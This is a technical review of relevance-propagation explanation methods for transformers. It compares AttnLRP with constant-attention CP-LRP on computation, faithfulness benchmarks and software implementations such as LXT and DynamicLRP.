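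Mixture-of-experts models also multiply experts' outputs by routing weights. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts for each token. The model keeps the few highest-scoring experts, applies a softmax to their scores, and uses the resulting weights to sum their outputs. AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to the experts' outputs and sends the other half through the softmax to the router. CP-LRP, as extended by Achtibat and colleagues, treats the routing weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the experts.

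Neither method explains why the model rejected the other experts. The rejected experts' scores don't enter the softmax, so they receive no relevance, even if one expert narrowly missed selection. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related problem. When a small change in the input swaps one expert for another, the output can jump, and at that point the model has no gradient. Explanations on either side of the jump may differ sharply.

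### How much computation the constants save

Each constant removes a branch of the backward pass, along with the matrix products in that branch:

| Held constant | Backward work that a program can skip |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | Query and key matrices; three of the four attention products |
| Gates | One of the three feed-forward matrices |
| Routing weights | The router's matrix |
| Normalisation factors | Nothing compared with AttnLRP, which also holds them constant |

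In the example model shaped like Llama 2 7B, the query and key matrices hold 34 million (17%) of each block's 202 million weights, and the gate matrix holds 45 million (22%). A pass that treats attention and gates as constant therefore skips 39% of the backward work with the blocks' weight matrices.

The saving on a whole explanation is smaller, because the forward pass still computes every query, key and gate. The table gives the operations for one forward pass and one relevance pass, estimated for this report from the model's dimensions. The last column is for a model of the same shape that accepts longer inputs.

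| Trillions of operations | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 14.2 | 137 | 2,570 |
| Attention constant | 12.9 (−9%) | 115 (−16%) | 1,660 (−36%) |
| Attention and gates constant | 11.4 (−20%) | 103 (−25%) | 1,560 (−39%) |

Constant gates save slightly more than constant attention on short inputs, but constant attention saves more on long ones because the attention products grow with the square of the input length. If those products accounted for nearly all the computation, constant attention would halve the total.

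Checkpointing reduces the percentage saved because it adds a second forward pass that the constants don't shorten. At 4,096 tokens with checkpointing, treating attention as constant saves 11% instead of 16%, and treating both attention and gates as constant saves 17% instead of 25%.

Ali and colleagues likewise expect CP-LRP to run at least as fast as gradient × input, and typically faster, because it simplifies the gradient computation. How much faster depends partly on the software. With plain attention, the saving in time could exceed the saving in operations, because constant attention avoids writing and rereading tables of relevance as large as the attention tables, which AttnLRP has to do. With fused attention, the saving may be smaller. The backward routine usually computes the gradients for queries, keys and values together, so it may carry out the three unneeded products anyway.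 The program would then save only the work with the query and key matrices, about 6% of the total at 4,096 tokens.

Treating attention weights as constants saves little memory, because the backward pass still needs the weights to propagate relevance to the values. It must either store them or keep the queries and keys to recompute them.

Constant attention saves less in image models. For ViT-B-16, which has a width of 768 and represents an image as 197 tokens, it saves about 11% of the operations if every linear layer uses the ε-rule. With the γ-rule in the feed-forward layers, the saving falls to between 3% and 7%, depending on how many matrix products the rule's implementation needs. A more efficient implementation of the γ-rule would save much more than skipping the softmax.

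In mixture-of-experts models, treating the routing weights as constants saves almost no computation. The router of Mixtral 8x7B has about 33,000 parameters per block, while a single expert has 176 million. The saving would not justify even a small loss of accuracy.

Constant attention is easier to justify where it barely changes the result. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) chose its propagation rules separately for each architecture. In one model of cell biology, it replaced AttnLRP with constant attention and got rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 between the two sets of relevances.

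## How much accuracy is lost when attention and gates are held constant?

Holding attention and gates constant saves between a fifth and two fifths of the computation for one explanation, according to the estimates above for a model shaped like Llama 2 7B. The effect on accuracy varies much more. In published comparisons, CP-LRP's performance ranges from about half as good as AttnLRP's to clearly better, depending on the model and the test.

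### Replacing the rules one step at a time

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested the effect of each constant separately. They started with CP-LRP in every layer, then switched one type of layer at a time to AttnLRP's rules and scored the explanations after each switch.

| | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
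| All constant (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Full rules for attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Full rules for gates too | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Full rules for expert routing too | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The two Llama columns give faithfulness scores, and the other two give top-1 accuracy on SQuAD v2. For the film reviews, the explained output came from a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen model. Flan-T5-XL usually answers the questions directly, so its heatmaps explain only the first token of the answer. Mixtral writes full sentences, so each of its heatmaps is the sum of the heatmaps for every token in the answer.

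On Llama 2 7B, holding attention and gates constant lowers the score by about 30%, and each accounts for roughly half of the drop. The standard errors are about 0.05 on the reviews and 0.13 on Wikipedia, so the drop isn't due to chance. At the length of the Wikipedia passages, holding both constant reduces computation by about 20%. CP-LRP is still far better than gradient × input, which takes about as much computation and scored 0.12 and 0.18 on these tests.

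The loss on Mixtral is much larger. CP-LRP found the marked answer 50% of the time, slightly less often than gradient × input (56%), while AttnLRP found it 96% of the time. The last step, adding the routing rules, accounted for 18 of the 46 percentage points between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Holding the routing weights constant is therefore a very bad tradeoff, because the router is so small that skipping it saves almost no computation.

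Overlap with the marked answer shows a similar pattern, rising from 0.40 to 0.72 on Mixtral but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on Flan-T5-XL.

The steps always came in the same order, so the table doesn't show what the gate rules would add if attention stayed constant. This gap matters because Jafari and colleagues use that combination for their activation-patching estimates. Holding attention constant while using the full rules for gates and routing would keep most of the savings on long inputs and, on this evidence, might also keep a good part of the accuracy.

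### Images

Vision transformers lose much less. In the γ-rule results given earlier, CP-LRP trailed AttnLRP only slightly, with 6.06 against 6.19 on ViT-B-16.

This small gap is one reason Achtibat and colleagues advise skipping the softmax when speed matters. Skipping it also avoids some of the noise that gradients pick up there. It loses little accuracy on these models, but by the earlier estimate it saves only 3% to 7% of the operations.

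Holding attention constant can even give better results on a different kind of test, which scores methods for placing relevance on the labelled object. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a new attribution rule that holds attention weights constant scored 0.711 on ViT-B-16, compared with 0.624 when the ordinary gradient went through the attention block instead, and 0.644 for AttnLRP.

AttnLRP does better than the new rule on removal tests, reversing the earlier order. Over the first 20% of pixel removals, AttnLRP scored 6.43 and the new rule 7.48, or 6.78 with settings chosen for such tests (lower is better). A network may well use the background, so an explanation that stays on the object can look tidier but be less faithful. The new rule also differs from AttnLRP in several other ways, so only the comparison of 0.711 with 0.624 isolates the treatment of attention, and that comparison uses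 an ordinary gradient rather than AttnLRP's rule.

Results in cell biology are mixed as well. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* reports three faithfulness comparisons between LRP with constant attention and LRP with AttnLRP's rules. AttnLRP did better in two (1.283 against 1.198, and 5.140 against 4.948) and worse in the third (0.945 against 1.085).

### The grammar benchmark

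The largest comparison on language models is the subject-verb agreement test by Arras and colleagues, which has roughly 29,000 samples. They took Wikipedia sentences with one to four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, each opposite in grammatical number to the subject, and used a parser to identify the subject.

GPT-2 and Llama received only the text before the verb, typically 8 or 9 tokens. BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, so it received the whole sentence, typically 28 tokens. The six models predicted the right verb form in 92% to 97% of cases, and the scores cover only these correct predictions.

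Besides CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the benchmark includes ALTI-Logit, gradient norm and gradient × input, which was described earlier. ALTI-Logit (Ferrando et al., 2023) also splits up the logit and holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant. It traces contributions back through attention but stops at the output of each feed-forward layer, and it uses a second forward pass instead of a backward pass. It has no version for BERT. Gradient norm scores a token by the size of its gradient.

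The mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 means that the subject always ranks first, were:

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
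| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP outperforms CP-LRP on the BERT and Llama models but does worse on both GPT-2 models. With this many sentences, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.003, which is too small to explain the reversal.

Two other measures agree with it. In the next table, the first number is the fraction of sentences in which the subject is among the two highest-ranked tokens. The second is the fraction of all positive relevance that falls on the subject.

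| | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775, 0.260 | 0.641, 0.224 | 0.705, 0.318 | 0.779, 0.351 | 0.884, 0.387 | 0.885, 0.364 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688, 0.208 | 0.560, 0.187 | 0.738, 0.367 | 0.823, 0.407 | 0.690, 0.221 | 0.747, 0.241 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867, 0.342 | 0.885, 0.402 | 0.690, 0.288 | 0.614, 0.266 |
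| Gradient norm | 0.775, 0.245 | 0.555, 0.177 | 0.592, 0.255 | 0.579, 0.265 | 0.283, 0.151 | 0.275, 0.143 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292, 0.095 | 0.212, 0.077 | 0.262, 0.152 | 0.321, 0.198 | 0.365, 0.183 | 0.377, 0.192 |
| Random | 0.080, 0.040 | 0.080, 0.040 | 0.277, 0.151 | 0.277, 0.151 | 0.241, 0.127 | 0.241, 0.127 |

The fourth measure is the flawed one from the first section, which penalises positive relevance outside the subject. Gradient × input scores highest on it, at 0.50 to 0.61. The gradient norm scores only 0.04 to 0.15 because it is never negative, so all the relevance it assigns outside the subject is penalised.

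ALTI-Logit ranks the subject best in GPT-2, although CP-LRP assigns slightly more of its relevance to the subject. Both methods hold attention constant, and both fall well behind AttnLRP on Llama. The reversal between the two models therefore probably has something to do with attention, not just with one implementation of CP-LRP.

### Why does the order reverse?

Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the reversal, since most of the models' components are similar. A few possible explanations can be checked against the published numbers.

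Achtibat and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's advantage to the number of non-linear parts in a model. They describe Flan-T5-XL as having only standard attention and feed-forward layers, while Llama 2 adds gates and Mixtral adds gates and routing. The advantage is smallest for Flan-T5-XL, larger for Llama 2 and largest for Mixtral. But their description of Flan-T5-XL is doubtful, because its published configuration specifies gated feed-forward layers.

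The grammar benchmark results fit this idea less well. BERT-base and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a width of 768, and neither has gates, yet AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on one and worse on the other. GPT-2 XL has 48 softmaxes, one per block, while Llama 3.2 1B has 16 softmaxes and 16 gates. If every softmax and gate hurt CP-LRP, it should do worse on GPT-2 XL than on Llama, but its largest lead is on GPT-2 XL. The number of non-linear parts may affect the size of the gap, but it doesn't determine which method does better.

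Model size doesn't explain the reversal either. The gap in mean reciprocal rank narrows from 0.28 to 0.14 between the smaller and larger Llama models, while CP-LRP's lead on GPT-2 grows from 0.07 to 0.10.

A more likely cause is the special token that many models place at the start of the text. Attention heads often put a lot of weight on it, an effect known as an attention sink. When attention is held constant, all of a head's relevance goes to the values it read, so the start token can receive a large share. When Achtibat and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B the question about Mount Everest, CP-LRP focused strongly on the start token, while AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the correct answer. Arras and colleagues show heatmaps for Llama 3.2 1B in which ALTI-Logit gives the start token high importance.

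The scores fit this suspicion. On Llama 3.2 1B, CP-LRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 69% of sentences, yet its mean reciprocal rank was only 0.533. Second place counts 1/2 and lower places at most 1/3, so exactly one token must have outranked the subject in at least 31% of sentences. The same calculation for GPT-2 small gives at most 24%.

The special tokens also match the pattern across models. Llama's tokenizer adds a start token and BERT's adds special tokens at both ends of the input, but GPT-2's adds none by default. Flan-T5, on which CP-LRP did nearly as well as AttnLRP, has no start token either.

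This is still a guess, and it can't be the whole explanation. In the Normandy example from the first section, CP-LRP's top token was an ordinary word, and a start token doesn't obviously account for the 18 points that Mixtral gained from its routing rules. Anyone with the stored relevances could test the idea with very little computation and no new backward passes, by leaving the special tokens out of the ranking and recomputing the scores.

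### The same model under different tests

Which method scores better can also depend on the test. You et al. compared the two methods on BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). For each token, they measured the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the predicted logit when the model can't attend to that token. They then correlated these effects with the relevances. They also ran a removal test much like the faithfulness score.

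| | SST: correlation | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agrees far better with the single removals, but AttnLRP has a slightly higher removal score. Each method did better on one half of that score. AttnLRP was better at finding the words that matter, since removing the most relevant tokens first brought the output down to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP was better at identifying unimportant words, since removing the least relevant tokens first left the output at 1.00, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP.

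On full reviews, the correlations are nearly equal and CP-LRP wins the removal test.

The last row of the table shows that, on full reviews, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gives less than half the removal score of either LRP method. Reviewers usually make their point several times in a long review, so deleting one word changes little even if the word is part of the evidence. Correlation with leave-one-out effects is therefore a weak standard for long texts. It is more useful for short sentences, where CP-LRP's lead is hard to dismiss.

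These results also show that the better rule does not depend on model family alone. With BERT-base, AttnLRP does better on the grammar test, while CP-LRP does better on most of these measures. The models are not identical, since the classifiers had further training, and the targets also differ. Still, someone who read only one of the two papers would choose the wrong rule for BERT.

You et al. attribute much of the difference to the softmax rule. They kept AttnLRP in most of the network and held attention constant in one layer at a time, then in the first few layers and in the last few. The correlation improved most when they changed the middle and later layers. On SST, the best single layers to change were around the 6th and 10th of 12. In early layers, AttnLRP's own rules could work better.

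That suggests using full rules in the early layers and constant attention in later ones, which would also save some of the computation. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the paper doesn't propose this combination as a method.

The softmax may not be the only source of error. In small networks with linear attention, which have no softmax, AttnLRP's correlation with the leave-one-out effects was 0.07 for one grouping of the products and −0.07 for the other. The half rule can apparently go wrong too, at least in a toy network that classifies digits with 85% accuracy.

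### Relevance for positions

Holding attention constant also hides how a model uses word order. Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers need to encode each token's position. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles that depend on the position.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP methods for transformers, including AttnLRP, overlook the relevance of positions. Their method treats each input as a token paired with its position and assigns relevance to both. For position encodings that are added to token embeddings, it uses the ε-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to contribution. If an embedding contributes 3 and its position 1 to a number with a relevance of 4, the position receives 1. For rotary encodings, half the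 relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation. The method collects these shares separately in every layer and adds only the positive ones to the token's total.

CP-LRP gives the queries and keys no relevance, so the rotary rule can't be combined with it.

The test used Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on film reviews. In the table, the first measure tracks the model's confidence in the right class as the input changes, and the second tracks how much its output differs from the original output.

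| | Confidence (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 |
| Positions only | 0.771 | 6.79 |
| Tokens and positions | 0.796 | 6.52 |
| Tokens and positions, without the separate positive sums | 0.759 | 7.12 |

Surprisingly, the row for positions does about as well as AttnLRP without any relevance from the token embeddings. Its name is slightly misleading, because the rotary rule takes its relevance directly from the queries and keys. The row therefore measures how well tokens can be ranked by relevance that CP-LRP never computes. This is indirect evidence that constant attention discards something useful in Llama models, though Bakish and colleagues didn't set out to compare CP-LRP with AttnLRP.

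The improvement over AttnLRP is less certain because it depends heavily on how relevance is added up. Without the separate positive sums, the combined method does worse than AttnLRP on confidence. The paper's headline claim that the combined method cut the error by 51% on the much smaller TinyLlama is also wrong. That is the result for positions alone (8.07 to 3.92), and the combined method cut the error by 39%.

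On Llama 3 8B, used without further training, adding positions reduced the error by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on next-word prediction. The researchers suggest that positions matter less to the prediction in the longer Wikipedia texts. On DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the combined method was better at finding unimportant parts of the image in all three model sizes, but it did worse than AttnLRP at finding the important parts in half of the comparisons.

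### A test on newer models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, an independent comparison from April 2026, found hardly any difference. It explains mistakes by small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on four common benchmarks. The target is the wrong token's logit minus that of a better alternative. For each of 60 mistakes, the test masked the highest-ranked input tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

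| | Tokens masked, on average | Mistakes changed | Relevance on the top ten content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 0.52 |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 0.44 |

In one case, the model had to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it used a comma. The gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP methods highlighted words such as "not allowed" and "commas", and AttnLRP did so a little more sharply.

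The paper calls the two methods comparable and says that this matches the small gap in the original AttnLRP paper. The gap there was small for the vision models and Flan-T5-XL, but not for Llama 2 or Mixtral. Qwen3 has the same kind of gated feed-forward layers as Llama 2, so one would have expected a large gap.

The test itself may be part of the reason. It uses only the top of each ranking, and a method needs to find just one or two decisive words to do well. The faithfulness score uses the whole ranking, including the unimportant words at the bottom. The sharpness measure in the last column also leaves out special tokens, which would hide any relevance that CP-LRP wrongly moves between them. With only 60 cases, a difference of 0.3 tokens could come from a handful of them.

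One of the four benchmarks, GAIA2, has prompts that average 12,374 tokens. Holding attention constant would save the most computation there, but the published averages combine all four benchmarks, so they don't show whether it also loses more accuracy on such long inputs.

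## Can a modified gradient give the same relevance faster?

A modified gradient gives the same relevance faster because it keeps the propagation rules and changes only how the software computes them. In tests on short sentences, it made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Holding attention and gates constant also saves computation, but it changes the rules and therefore the explanation.

### Two ways to program the same rules

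All the programs in this section run on PyTorch, which records every operation of the forward pass in a graph. In the backward pass, it visits the operations in reverse order and calls a backward function for each one. Normally this function multiplies the incoming gradient by the operation's derivative.

Explicit LRP software replaces the backward functions so that the backward pass carries relevances instead of gradients. Zennit does this for whole layers and uses "composites" to assign a rule to each layer. The original version of LXT supplies its own copy of each operation, which runs the ordinary forward step but uses an LRP rule for the backward step. It has to replace every operation whose gradient differs from its propagation rule. That includes the addition in a residual connection, because a gradient passes the same number to both terms of a sum, while LRP divides relevance between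 them.

To modify the gradient, the programmer rewrites a few lines of the forward code so that PyTorch treats certain quantities as constants, and leaves most backward functions unchanged. After an ordinary backward pass, multiplying any activation by its gradient gives its relevance.

Arras and colleagues trace the technique to a 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues. In 2024, Jafari and colleagues used it for state-space models, which are sequence models that work without attention. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP, proved that it matches the explicit rules, and released the program LRPx.

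### The proof for the half rule

PyTorch's detach function returns a quantity with the same value as its input but no link to the computation graph, so its gradient is zero. Below, const(·) stands for this function. Because const(·) never changes a value, the model's output stays the same.

The technique relies on one relation, which has to hold at every point in the network:

relevance = activation × gradient of the target with respect to it

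It holds at the output, where the gradient is 1 and the relevance is the target itself. If every layer preserves it during the backward pass, it also holds at the inputs.

For a product p = ab, the half rule should give each factor half of the product's relevance. The rewritten forward step is

p = ½ab + const(½ab)

Only the first term has a gradient. With f as the target,

∂f/∂a = ½b · ∂f/∂p

Rₐ = a · ∂f/∂a = ½ab · ∂f/∂p

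Rₐ = ½p · ∂f/∂p = ½Rₚ

The same steps give ½Rₚ for b. In the earlier example, an attention weight of 0.5 multiplied a value of 4, and the product had a relevance of 2, so the gradient at the product is 1. An ordinary backward pass would give the weight a relevance of 0.5 · 4 · 1 = 2 and the value 4 · 0.5 · 1 = 2. With half the product held constant, each gets 1.

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) applies the halving to the two factors instead, replacing each matrix M with ½M + const(½M). This is equivalent because the gradient that reaches each factor is still halved. Halving both the product and its factors would leave each factor with a quarter of the relevance.

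### The other layers

Linear layers and additions need no changes, because the ε-rule with ε = 0 divides relevance exactly as gradient × input does (see the section on linear layers).

An activation function g should pass its relevance through unchanged. The rewritten step treats it as multiplication by a fixed number:

y = x · const(g(x)/x)

The gradient with respect to x is then g(x)/x times the gradient with respect to y. Multiplying by x gives g(x) · ∂f/∂y, which is y's relevance. For SiLU at x = 2, g(x)/x is 0.88, whereas the true derivative is 1.09. At x = 0 the ratio is undefined, so Arras and colleagues set the output to a constant 0, which loses no relevance.

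The modified gradient treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, which makes the layer linear. For CP-LRP, it also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. AttnLRP's rule for softmax already matches the ordinary gradient, so the softmax needs no change.

In pseudocode, with scaling factors left out:

```
halve(t) = 0.5*t + const(0.5*t)

# activation function
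y = x * const(g(x) / x)

# normalisation (RMSNorm)
y = x / const(root_mean_square(x))

# gated feed-forward layer
h = halve(activation(W1 x) * (W2 x))

# attention in AttnLRP
scores = halve(Q @ transpose(K))
output = halve(softmax(scores) @ V)

# attention in CP-LRP
output = const(softmax(Q @ transpose(K))) @ V

# the explanation
target.backward()
relevance = sum(embedding * embedding.gradient)   # one sum per token
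```

To get the relevance of a product inside the model, the program has to read the gradient after the halving step, because the gradient before that step is already half as large.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The proof for linear layers sets ε to 0, which Arras and colleagues count as an advantage. An explicit program needs ε in its divisions, but the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary, and ε absorbs some relevance. The modified gradient has no such division, but it still multiplies by the same large positive and negative weights, so it does not reduce the noise from contributions that nearly cancel.

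Some users choose a larger ε to damp this noise. A modified gradient can reproduce the effect if the program multiplies the gradient at each linear layer's output by z/(z + ε·sign(z)), where z is the unit's sum. This brings back the extra operations on every linear layer, which are some of the computation that the technique is meant to avoid.

Biases absorb the same share of relevance in both versions, so they don't break the equivalence.

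The γ-rule and the positive-only rule do require changes to the linear layers. For the positive-only rule, Arras and colleagues write the output as

z = z⁺ · const(z/z⁺)

where z⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions. In the small network from the first section, h₁ had contributions of 2 and −1, so z is 1, z⁺ is 2, and the constant is ½. The gradient of the output with respect to h₁ is 3. The first input therefore gets 2 · ½ · 3 = 3 and the second gets 0, the same as under the explicit rule. The same construction should work for the γ-rule. In either case, the program still has to compute the extra matrix products, so the modified gradient saves much less.

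The technique also assumes that g(x)/x stays within reasonable bounds. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, it lies between 0 and 1. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) warns that the ratio can grow without limit in networks that use sigmoid or tanh. This is true for sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at x = 0 and so gives a ratio of about 500 at x = 0.001, but not for tanh, because tanh(x)/x never exceeds 1. Explicit LRP software has the same problem with sigmoid one step later, when the ε-rule divides the relevance by a sum close to zero.

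### The measured gain

Software that applies the ε-rule explicitly takes longer because the rule has three element-wise steps at every linear layer. With a modified gradient, the linear layers need only the matrix product, and the multiplication by the input happens once, at the end. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* shows why this works for a feed-forward layer. It writes the rules for two linear layers and the SiLU between them as one formula, in which each multiplication by an activation cancels a division further down, leaving only the ratio SiLU(x)/x.

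Arras and colleagues timed AttnLRP in LRPx against the explicit version of LXT, using the first 1,000 sentences of their grammar benchmark, 32-bit numbers and two types of GPU. These are the median speedups:

| Model | Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.83 to 1.98 | 45% to 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.54 to 1.61 | 35% to 38% |

The modified gradient saves more time than holding attention and gates constant, and it gives the same relevance apart from rounding and the effect of ε. Holding attention and gates constant saves about 20% of the computation on Llama 2 7B but lowers the faithfulness score by about 30%. Users can also combine the two methods, since CP-LRP works with a modified gradient too.

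The speedup may be smaller on large models and long inputs. The benchmark's inputs are typically under 30 tokens, so the GPU does little arithmetic per operation, and the fixed time needed to start each operation makes up much of the runtime. This gives a large advantage to a program with fewer operations.

For 512 tokens and a width of 4,096, the three extra steps were estimated in the section on time to take almost half as long as a matrix product. If linear layers accounted for all the work, a forward pass and an explicit relevance pass would take 2.5 units of time, compared with 2 for the modified gradient, a speedup of only 1.25. The explicit rules for attention and other layers would increase the speedup by an amount that depends on the code.

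The modified gradient should also need less memory. With the weight gradients switched off, PyTorch can pass a gradient through a linear layer using only the layer's weights. The explicit ε-rule also needs the layer's inputs and outputs, so the program has to store or recompute them.

### LXT's fast and explicit versions

LXT now offers both approaches, but its developers maintain only the modified gradient, which they recommend to most users as "significantly faster and easier to use". One function call patches a supported model, and the rest is an ordinary backward pass. The developers warn that frequent updates to the Hugging Face library break code that depends on it, which is a reason to patch models instead of keeping edited copies.

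The explicit version remains useful for debugging and for understanding the rules. It includes edited code for Llama, T5 and Mixtral. The published, non-exhaustive list of models for the fast version covers Llama, Qwen, Gemma, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, but not T5 or Mixtral. AttnLRP's full rules gained the most accuracy on Mixtral, so users who want that gain may have to write the patch themselves or rely on code that no one maintains.

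The fast version starts the backward pass from 1, and the user multiplies the resulting gradient by the input to get the relevance. The explicit version starts from the logit and gives the relevance directly. Starting the fast version from the logit by mistake would multiply every relevance by that logit. A positive logit would leave the order of the tokens unchanged, but a negative one would reverse it.

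Negative logits are common in GPT-2, and LXT's documentation warns that they can flip the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. It suggests either explaining the chosen logit minus the average of all the logits, or using CP-LRP, as Arras and colleagues recommend for this model.

LXT also marks its Qwen3 support as experimental because relevance is skewed toward the first token. This skew affects how to interpret the close results for AttnLRP and CP-LRP on Qwen3 in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, whose sharpness measure leaves out special tokens.

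LXT relies on Zennit for the γ-rule, which Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists along with the positive-only rule and several others. Zennit's rules compute relevances explicitly, so LXT patches them to return gradients instead, but the extra matrix products remain.

Commercial users face another cost. According to LXT's project page, LRP is a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use.

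### DynamicLRP

Both versions of LXT need some work for each new architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which works on elementary operations instead of layers. It has rules for 47 operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping, and applies the matching rule at each step of PyTorch's graph of the forward pass. autoLRP, another PyTorch package, also works on individual operations and needs no changes to the model's code.

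PyTorch's graph doesn't store every value that an explicit LRP rule needs. For c = a + b, the gradient passes the same number to a and b whatever their values, so PyTorch doesn't store them, but an explicit rule uses both values to divide the relevance. The modified gradient avoids this problem because it multiplies by activations only where the user wants to read relevance.

DynamicLRP solves it with placeholders, which Lee and colleagues call promises:

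1. At the addition, the program creates a placeholder for the missing values and continues down the graph without dividing the relevance.
2. It records each operation it passes until it reaches one whose output it can recover from stored data.
3. It runs the recorded operations forward from there to rebuild the missing value.
4. Once it has both values, it divides the relevance and applies the rules of the operations it skipped.

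Residual connections can stall this process because one branch may need a value from the other, which in turn needs relevance from the first. The program then searches ahead for the missing value and delays passing on the relevance until all of it has arrived. Later explanations of the same model can reuse the recorded paths, which shortens the search.

The recorded paths never overlap, so rebuilding the missing values repeats each forward operation at most once. This is why the running time stays in the same class as an ordinary backward pass, as the section on time described. The bound on extra memory is

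O(|V| · S)

where |V| is the number of operations that may need a placeholder and S is the size of the largest stored activation. Additions and similar operations make up 224 of the 779 operations in ViT-B-16, and 798 of the 5,713 in Flan-T5-large. The bound grows with depth, because each block has its own additions, and with input length, because S grows. It is a loose one for transformers. The largest activation may be an attention table, while most placeholders hold much smaller hidden states.

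Lee and colleagues checked 15 image, text and audio models and found rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. The 25 operations without rules were 24 split operations in Mamba, a state-space model, and one weight-normalisation step in an audio model. The counts for the individual models add up to 30,865, not 31,465, but the percentage is the same with either total. A February 2026 revision gives 99.99%.

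Coverage means that the program has a rule for an operation, not that the rule gives an accurate explanation. The rule for addition shows the difference. In the revised paper, it divides relevance by absolute size:

Rₐ = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

For the earlier sum of 100 and −99.7, each term receives about half the relevance, instead of 333 and −332 times the relevance. This is much more stable, but it ignores signs, as the counterexample of Bach and colleagues in the first section does, so a term that lowers the sum is credited with raising it. DynamicLRP therefore doesn't compute quite the same relevance as AttnLRP, even where the rules for all the other layers agree.

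Its explanations still did well in tests. On SQuAD v2, the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer for 95% of questions with Flan-T5-large and 94% with RoBERTa-large.

### Speeds on image models

Lee and colleagues also measured speed and memory on two image classifiers. The faithfulness scores come from replacing pixels with blurred ones.

| Model | Method | Explanations per second | Peak memory | Faithfulness score |
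|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Gradient × input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB | 0.00 |
| | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
| | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |
| VGG16 | Plain gradient | 156.83 | 0.89 GB | 0.73 |
| | LRP in Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB | 1.69 |
| | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB | 1.77 |

The paper is inconsistent about which dataset was used with each model. The text pairs ViT-B-16 with ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and VGG16 with CIFAR-10, but the table captions reverse the pairing. This shouldn't affect speed or memory, since all the images entered the models at 224 by 224 pixels, but it makes the faithfulness scores hard to compare with those in other papers.

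DynamicLRP is 1.6 times as fast as AttnLRP on the transformer but uses two thirds more memory. On VGG16, it is slower than Zennit and uses more memory. Lee and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's lower memory use to its software, which stores only parts of the graph. Gradient × input used the most memory on ViT-B-16, although it needs no more stored values than LRP. The reason is less clear, but the weight gradients may have been turned on.

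All of these methods take one forward and one backward pass, but gradient × input is ten times as fast as AttnLRP on the same model. Someone who plans a large job by counting passes could therefore underestimate its running time by a factor of ten. The extra speed is no advantage here, because gradient × input's explanations were no better than random ones.

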